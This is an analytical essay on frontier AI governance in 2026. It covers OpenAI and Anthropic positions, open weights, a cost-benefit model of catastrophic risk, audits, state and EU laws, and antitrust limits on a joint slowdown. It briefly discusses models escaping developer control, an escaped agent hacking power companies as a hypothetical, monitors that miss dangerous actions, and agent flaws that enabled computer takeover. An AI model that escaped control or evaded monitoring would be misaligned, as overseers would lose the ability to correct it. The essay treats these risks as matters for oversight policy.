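OpenAI has drawn a similar line since at least May 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* called for strict oversight of the most powerful future systems but for companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licenses or audits. OpenAI thought the models of the time posed risks in line with those of other internet technologies.

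OpenAI's *Our principles*, from April 2026, is more explicit about power. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, Altman presents a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which people in general share that power. OpenAI promises to work for the second by giving everyone access and leaving important decisions about AI to democratic processes. OpenAI (2026) repeated the commitment in a June policy agenda, pledging to resist the consolidation of power.

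The principles are more cautious than the October interview. OpenAI offers users broad autonomy but also promises to minimize catastrophic harm, local harm and corrosive effects on society. When unsure, it intends to start with tighter restrictions and loosen them as evidence accumulates. It can also imagine periods when it would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

On 30 November, OpenAI cited human empowerment as its reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. In October, Altman had made an exception for a serious loss of control, which he would not accept. OpenAI now went further and wanted to limit capability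 itself, because even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control. Altman expects the limits to rise as safety measures improve and human abilities grow.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded to the interview by telling Politico that its proposed rules apply only to frontier models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) supports this, explaining that the rules would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular outside reviews. The rules would apply to several companies and give none of them exclusive control, so they would not create anything close to the single laboratory that Altman described.

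Amodei argues for AI's benefits at least as strongly as Altman does. In his September essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks not building AI would deprive people of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

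Amodei mostly describes what AI could produce, such as cures and economic growth, whereas Altman also cares about who gets to use it. A drug discovered with AI can help millions of patients who have never used the model, so limits on access seem less harmful on Amodei's account than they would if using the model were itself part of the benefit.

Critics close to President Trump accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it supports safety rules because they would protect large companies from competitors. Altman's remarks about a single laboratory touched on this charge, according to the Free Press Journal. Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting developers with revenue or training spending below a certain level, Fortune (2026) reports.

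Exempting small developers is a good answer to the charge of regulatory capture, but it creates a safety risk. A small firm could copy some of a larger model's dangerous abilities by training its own model on the larger model's answers, and attackers might then turn to the exempt model. Any such exemption means accepting some of this risk to keep the market open.

In practice, the companies disagree most clearly over state law. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes two versions of a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI. Anthropic supported one that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Both companies would leave most uses of AI alone and differ mainly over how closely outsiders should check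 the most advanced developers.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the most extensive way to distribute it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the developer decides, while chatbot users depend on a company that can raise the price, refuse a request or withdraw the model. Researchers can also study the model directly, and Axios notes that open models are especially valuable to them.

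When Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026, Hindustan Times reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also called for lower barriers to open models in the United States. Meta accepts limits too. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

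Meta's delay is evidence that a supporter of open models will sometimes hold one back. It is weaker evidence that the industry can do without common rules, because Meta's caution doesn't bind other developers.

Timing is especially important for open weights because once people have downloaded them, the developer can't recall the copies or stop people from sharing them. If testers find a jailbreak in a hosted model, the company can install a better classifier for every user that day. With an open model, it can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch, which attackers have little reason to do. The developer also can't see how people use the copies, so it may never learn that its first assessment was wrong.

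Altman has shown some sympathy for open models, admitting that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on the question. Kahn (2025) discussed this admission and asked how the company would reconcile it with security concerns. According to The Decoder, Altman also thinks the fears about publishing the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, proved exaggerated, but that the episode led OpenAI to release its models in stages.

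The GPT-2 case is a fair warning against exaggerated fear, but publishing a dangerous model is harder to reverse than holding back a harmless one. A developer can publish a harmless model six months late, losing six months of benefits, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous model.

### A cost-benefit test

Suppose releasing a model widely would bring 1,000 units of benefit and 10 units of everyday harm, such as scams and small hacks. The benefits are a hundred times the harms, which fits Altman's "orders of magnitude", and the net gain is 990 units.

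If the release also has a 0.1% chance of leading to a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000 units, the expected loss from catastrophe is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and the expected value of the release falls to −10. Altman can be right about nearly everything people do with the model and still be wrong to release it. His argument therefore depends on his exception for catastrophic risks.

A developer can also choose restricted access. Suppose this keeps 600 units of the benefits, causes 5 units of everyday harm and cuts the chance of catastrophe to a tenth of its level under wide release. Withholding the model altogether has a value of zero.

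| Chance of catastrophe under wide release | Value of wide release | Value of restricted access | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 890 | 585 | Wide release |
| 0.1% | −10 | 495 | Restricted access |
| 1% | −9,010 | −405 | Withhold |

Someone who applies the same rule to every capability can favor open access to a writing assistant, vetted access to a tool that attacks computer networks, and no access to one that designs new pathogens. On this reasoning, we can't infer much about people's values from whether they are "for wide access" or "for regulation". Two people with the same values could disagree about access because one puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and the other at 0.1%.

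Restricted access becomes the better choice once the probability of catastrophe reaches about 0.044%, but nobody can measure a probability that small with much confidence. Baker Botts observes that, judging by the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed, AI has not yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But an observer relying only on a clean record would need about 3,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance per release was below 0.1%. The industry has had far fewer, and each new model is more capable than the earlier ones.

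The calculation leaves out catastrophes that wide access might prevent. If defenders used the model to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from other causes by 0.15 percentage points, the expected benefit would be 1,500 units. The value of wide release in the middle row would then rise from −10 to 1,490, and wide release would be better than restricted access unless approved defenders could provide most of the same protection. This argument is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, where defenders benefit more slowly.

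The table also assumes that a developer never changes its mind. Suppose a company releases a model because it estimates the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, then learns a tenth of the way through the model's working life that the true figure is 1%. If the benefits and risks arrive evenly over time, withdrawing a hosted model at that point limits the expected loss to about 901 units. A company that has published the weights remains exposed to most of the 9,010. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore a stronger reason for caution with open weights than with a hosted model.

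Some people would reject the method because it treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a moderate loss that is sure to happen. They might refuse any avoidable risk of human extinction, whatever the benefits. Others would reply that this rule would forbid almost every powerful technology. The dispute matters less for everyday harms, which society can observe and correct as they arise.

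### Who sets the acceptable level of harm?

So far the companies have proposed most of the numerical thresholds. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and likely to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

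Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this threshold for blocking a model is very high and leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. The objection is partly right, because a model that seemed likely to kill 20 people could stay on the market under this power, and so could one that helped criminals steal billions through scams. But the bill's testing and reporting duties would not depend on that threshold, and fraud would remain a crime. The draft also shows that Anthropic, like Altman, is willing to have society accept some harm from AI rather than keep a model from everyone.

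Another gap in the threshold is that it specifies how large a harm must be but not how likely, since "foreseeable" doesn't set a probability. In the example above, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe was enough to make wide release a bad choice. A judge might reasonably decide that such a remote danger was neither foreseeable nor imminent, and the power to block a model would then be unavailable in the kind of case where it mattered most.

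Both companies say that the public should decide. In September, OpenAI wrote that any move to fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei's proposals wrong.

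Elected officials disagree widely about where those limits belong. Trump has argued that existing law enforcement is enough without new rules. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Democratic control therefore doesn't guarantee caution, and a company that promises to respect the public's choice still has to decide what to do before the public has made one.

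Altman's view of the government's role seems to have shifted. In the summer he told lawmakers that the state should fund safety testing instead of requiring approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. By November, OpenAI wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Requiring an outside body to accept the demonstration would look much like the approval he had opposed, while letting developers judge their own demonstrations would give the public little say in the level of risk.

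### People harmed by other people's use

The cost-benefit rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a release can pass even if it is very bad for some people. Suppose 1,000 users each gain one unit from a model and one victim of an AI-assisted scam loses 10. The net gain is still 990, but the victim may never have used the model or agreed to the risk.

This is a problem for Altman's appeal to agency. A person's freedom to make decisions is a good reason to let them take risks with their own money or time, but a much weaker reason to let them impose risks on strangers who had no say, like the retired teacher whose savings disappear.

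Defenders of wide access could answer that the users gain enough to repay the victim many times over. Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The test doesn't require them to pay, though, so the victim may receive nothing. The argument for accepting everyday harm would be more convincing if developers or their customers paid into a fund for victims, or carried insurance, as drivers do in many countries.

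Before any harm occurs, a regulator could also ask groups that scams often target, such as older people, how much risk they would accept and what protection they want. They might still choose wide access, since the same models could help them recognize a fraudulent message. None of this would help with a catastrophe that killed millions, because nobody could compensate the dead. Even someone who accepts the trade-off on scams therefore has another reason to treat such risks separately.

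### Concentrated control as a danger

Altman's other main argument is that restrictions can themselves be dangerous because they can leave too few people in charge of a very powerful technology. He made it again in August, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. A small group that controlled the most capable systems might use them to gain political power or ruin competitors, or might make bad decisions that nobody could correct. Amodei shares part of this concern and told Fortune that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power.

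This danger can change the result of the cost-benefit test. In the middle row of the table, restricted access was worth 495 units and wide release −10. If restriction also created a 0.05% chance that a small group would seize lasting control, and this were as bad as the other catastrophe, the expected loss would be 500 units. Restricted access would then be worth −5, almost the same as wide release. This probability is at least as hard to measure as that of the other catastrophe. Counting only one of the two dangers can make either policy look obviously right, depending on which one is counted.

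However, access to a product is different from control over it. The Decoder points out that in *Our principles* Altman offers wide access as the alternative to concentrated power without mentioning competing providers. OpenAI could give a billion people access to its models and still decide alone what those models refuse, how much they cost and when they change. In November the company added the argument that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentrated power.

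In 2023, OpenAI suggested that major governments might set up a single AI development project that many existing efforts would join. Anthropic's draft bill is less centralized, since several companies would still compete under its restrictions and the Department of Commerce would need a judge's permission to stop a model. Amodei (2026) is also somewhat wary of government, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it is usually for the best when states don't use their powers too hastily.

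Open weights spread control further, because the developer can no longer cut anyone off. But most people lack the computers to run the largest models, and the companies that can afford to train the next one keep their lead. The developer also can't cut off attackers, so releasing weights is easiest to defend for models well below the thresholds for severe harm.

Limits on public access also don't restrict the models that companies use internally. If a developer keeps its strongest model for its own researchers, power shifts from its customers to its executives. The controls Anthropic recommends on insiders, including the chief executive, would address this more directly than releasing an older model more widely. The limit on superintelligence that OpenAI proposed in November would too, if it covered systems the company used internally as well as those it sold.

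## What outside coordination exists and what it covers

By December 2026, frontier developers were exchanging warnings with one another, letting outsiders test their models, and operating under laws in Europe and California. None of these arrangements limits how fast a company may build its next model, although Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for such limits more openly than for almost anything else.

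### Sharing information

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information on flaws such as jailbreaks, on attempts to attack or misuse their models, and on worrying new capabilities. For example, if one company finds a prompt that defeats its biology classifier, the others can test it on their own systems before an attacker does.

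Sharing warnings through the Forum helps against attackers who move from one company's model to another's, and it takes few resources. But the Forum can't make a member act on a warning, and a developer outside it may never receive one. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that rivals could go further by testing models jointly and pooling resources. He thinks fear of competition law may deter them even when cooperation would clearly do good.

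### Testing by outsiders

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST), test frontier models. In 2025 the US center found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that could together have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within a day. The UK institute tested the same product's protections against biological misuse and reported a series of flaws for OpenAI to fix.

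The companies take part by choice. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the government to examine frontier models before release, but this is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and require tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

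Government testers mostly see a model that is nearly finished. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can watch how it trains and uses its models. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to admit such evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors regulators place in banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims.

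Such access matters a great deal for any agreement on the pace of AI development. Suppose several companies promised to wait 60 days before using a new model to improve the next one. If one of them started on the first day, an evaluator who could read its computing logs might notice, but an evaluator who could only test the released product could not.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has let them see everything an employee would. thezvi attributes this partly to intellectual property, since even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Protecting them is a fair reason for some limits, but an evaluator who can't see the secret parts of a training run also can't confirm that the company is keeping a promise about those parts.

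### Audits

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers of control it asks of each company:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
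- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

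The accord has since become somewhat more concrete. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The public can check whether the companies meet these dates, but a company that misses them faces no penalty.

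A larger weakness is that the accord requires the auditor to check whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company built a monitor that catches only 60% of dangerous actions, an auditor who confirmed that rate could report that the monitor worked as intended. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six clean audits might not be comparable.

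Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires audits, but only from 2028. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in seven months, so developers may release several more generations of models before the first audit.

### Binding rules

The European Union's AI Act gives a government more power over frontier models than either of the American state laws described below. Since August 2025 it has placed extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

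California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours.

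California has made voluntary promises enforceable, but it has also given companies a reason to promise less, because a developer can be fined for falling short of a demanding framework and is fairly safe with a vague one. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi takes this as evidence that a company will submit one text for the law and use another "for real". He also doubts that lawmakers could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. Anthropic may have a legitimate reason for keeping two documents, since the law and the policy define catastrophe differently, but the separation means that the state may be unable to enforce the stronger promise.

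Congress has passed no comparable law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled under Republican control, but that Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill. Trump could still veto it.

Amodei published his outline for such a law on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes its five principles:

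1. Developers assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party it authorizes, tests and audits the models. Authorities can block training, internal use or release if the danger to society is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
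4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator can extend the wait.
5. Models above a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or authorities can stop their training or deployment.

The first three would mostly make existing practices compulsory. The last two have no equivalent in current American law.

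### Talks between governments

In late September the White House announced a channel through which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began breaking into Chinese power companies, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and a call from Washington might prevent retaliation. The channel doesn't commit either country to testing its models or slowing their development.

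On 23 September, Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council, and one of Amodei's proposals concerned biological weapons. The briefing created no obligations, but the Council can impose them on states. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws to stop terrorists from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI could pass only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it.

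Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected the idea in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the country out of global governance.

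Amodei's position makes an agreement with China harder. He wants cooperation on safety, but also tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, so that American industry can slow down and still keep its lead. A lead gives the United States time to be careful, but China has little reason to accept limits that would preserve its disadvantage. It has more reason to cooperate on dangers that threaten it as much as anyone, such as an engineered epidemic or an escaped agent, and the incident channel is cooperation of this kind.

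### Why companies leave the pace to others

In July 2026, an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for slower AI development. Amodei linked to it in his essay of 12 September, where he proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination among companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, and coordination with authoritarian governments is a task for governments.

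Amodei has not always favored a slowdown. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because studying that year's models would not have taught researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Current models can, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

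This argument explains why time has become valuable, but a single company could take that time on its own. The main reason to leave the decision to others is competition. A company can add a biology classifier to a model and still sell it, but if it delays its next model, it has nothing new to sell in the meantime. Amodei's plan would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which only a shared limit can achieve.

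Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He argued that companies should first do what they could themselves, but would need governments for international coordination. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and Musk named no policy.

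OpenAI shifted toward common limits partly because of the summer's agent incidents. In an essay on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold. OpenAI's 30 November proposal builds on that essay, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

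Pachocki's monitoring requirement has an advantage over a fixed waiting period because it keeps a company below the threshold until its monitoring is good enough. A 60-day wait ends whether or not the researchers have learned anything. But companies would have to agree on how to measure both capability and monitoring, and a developer could tune its models to score well. Lawmakers could write a waiting period into law much sooner.

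### How competition law limits a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. Some, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, meaning a court doesn't ask whether they did any good. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

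A joint slowdown could fall into the *per se* category. If competing steelmakers agreed to produce less steel, a court would call it a restriction on output, and it might see an agreement to improve AI models more slowly the same way. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument could save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict output.

In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's ban on members bidding against each other on price. The society defended the ban by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger and left any exception to Congress. Developers who agreed among themselves that racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

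Holland & Knight expects a court to view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, much more favorably than a promise to slow down collectively. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats some joint research more leniently, but the firm considers its protection only partial.

| Action | Likely position under US competition law |
|---|---|
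| One company decides alone to delay a model | Lawful |
| Companies admit outside evaluators | Lawful, since it needs no agreement between rivals |
| Companies do safety research together | Usually judged by its benefits and harms |
| Companies agree to delay their models | At serious risk of being illegal |
| Companies jointly ask Congress to require a delay | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
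| Companies obey a law that requires a delay | Lawful |

This helps explain why executives who can't safely agree with one another on a slowdown can all call for one in public. But public statements are also risky. By 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also called xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026).

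The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and two chief executives can praise the same idea without making one. Damages could still be large because successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. In a hypothetical case where ten million subscribers paid $20 a month and a court found that a slowdown had made the service worth 5% less, the yearly loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. A company's lawyers would have to consider a similar calculation before any private meeting about pace.

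The risk also exists in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The case isn't a close match for a safety pact, because the carmakers held back an improvement that would have reduced harm. But it shows that European regulators will punish rivals for limiting technical progress together, even without an agreement on prices.

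*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that competition law might prevent even the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic raised in June. Amodei proposes government mediation or a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

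Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption would let the same companies discuss much more than safety. A narrower solution is for Congress or a regulator to set the waiting period, since the companies would then need no agreement and no exemption. Competition law also doesn't explain the pace a company sets on its own, since Anthropic could lawfully lengthen its 14-day wait as long as it made the decision alone.

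### What the arrangements cover

The table compares each measure that companies say the whole industry needs with the closest arrangement that existed in December 2026. Several of the measures come from Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, and others from OpenAI's November proposal or the executives' letter on DNA orders.

| Measure | Closest arrangement | Effect now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
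| Warnings about jailbreaks and threats | Frontier Model Forum | Encourages | Developers outside the Forum |
| Reports of serious incidents | EU AI Act; SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027 | Requires | No single authority receives them all |
| Outside tests before release | US and UK institutes | Checks, if the company agrees | No power to block a release |
| A strong safety argument, judged by a third party | EU AI Act | Requires the company to assess and reduce risks | No outside approval before release |
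| Model weights secure against leading states | EU AI Act | Requires adequate security | No fixed level such as RAND Level 4 |
| Independent audits | White House accord; Illinois SB 315 from 2028 | Encourages | No common auditor or method |
| Evaluators inside the company | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Checks those two companies | Limited access, and no duty on rivals |
| Screening of DNA orders | Federal policy NSTM-6 | Requires, for federally funded buyers, as it phases in | Private buyers |
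| A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next | None | None | Anthropic alone is trying 14 days |
| Shared capability thresholds | None | None | No agreed measure |
| Limits that include China | US–China incident channel | Encourages communication | No limits on development |

The existing laws mainly require companies to describe their risks, reduce them and report what goes wrong. A company can comply with these laws and still develop models as fast as it likes. The European Commission could in principle slow a developer by withdrawing a dangerous model from the market, but that power would do little about a model the company used only internally to build its successor. Both companies worry most about this internal use, which is also where the table has the most gaps.

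### Do the companies ask for rules that suit them?

Critics from across American politics suspect that developers want regulation to protect their market position. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that burdensome rules would crush new companies and that only established ones could afford to comply. It also questions whether the evaluators Amodei favors are independent of Anthropic. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that create a "moat" against competitors. The commission is investigating several leading AI companies.

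The argument about costs has some merit because an audit costs nearly as much for a small company as for a large one. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million.

Anthropic replies that its draft bill would exempt the small company. But a challenger with $600 million in revenue would still spend 1.7% of it, more than eighty times the percentage the leader would spend. The exemption therefore addresses the criticism better for start-ups than for the mid-sized companies most likely to threaten Anthropic.

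The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is harder to explain as self-interest. It would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, so it would mostly delay the leading companies and give others time to catch up. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Large companies usually prefer a single national rule and protection from lawsuits, so these positions are also evidence against self-interest.

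The companies' record of lobbying is mixed:

- In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety precautions before training. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.
- In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI urged California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead of adding its own.
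- In 2026, the two companies backed rival versions of the Massachusetts bill, with Anthropic on the stricter side.
- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI. Anthropic has given $20 million to one that supports safety rules.

Anthropic's record fits its public position better than OpenAI's does, but Anthropic has mostly supported rules close to what it already did. It had a published safety framework for two years before it endorsed a law requiring one, and it asked for mandatory evaluators after voluntarily admitting evaluators itself. A sincere company would adopt practices it believed in and then ask others to follow, but so would a company trying to burden its rivals while changing little itself. We therefore can't determine Anthropic's motive from this part of the record.

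OpenAI's turn toward common standards is too recent to judge. If Congress takes up a bill in 2027, the bill will probably have to specify who decides whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI will then have to support or oppose an actual regulator.

Lawmakers don't have to determine why companies want the rules before acting. They could adopt the waiting period, refuse an antitrust exemption, and have a public agency choose the auditors and pay them from a fee on developers. Companies that wanted the rules to keep out competitors would have good reason to resist these changes, which would take little away from companies that wanted the rules for safety.
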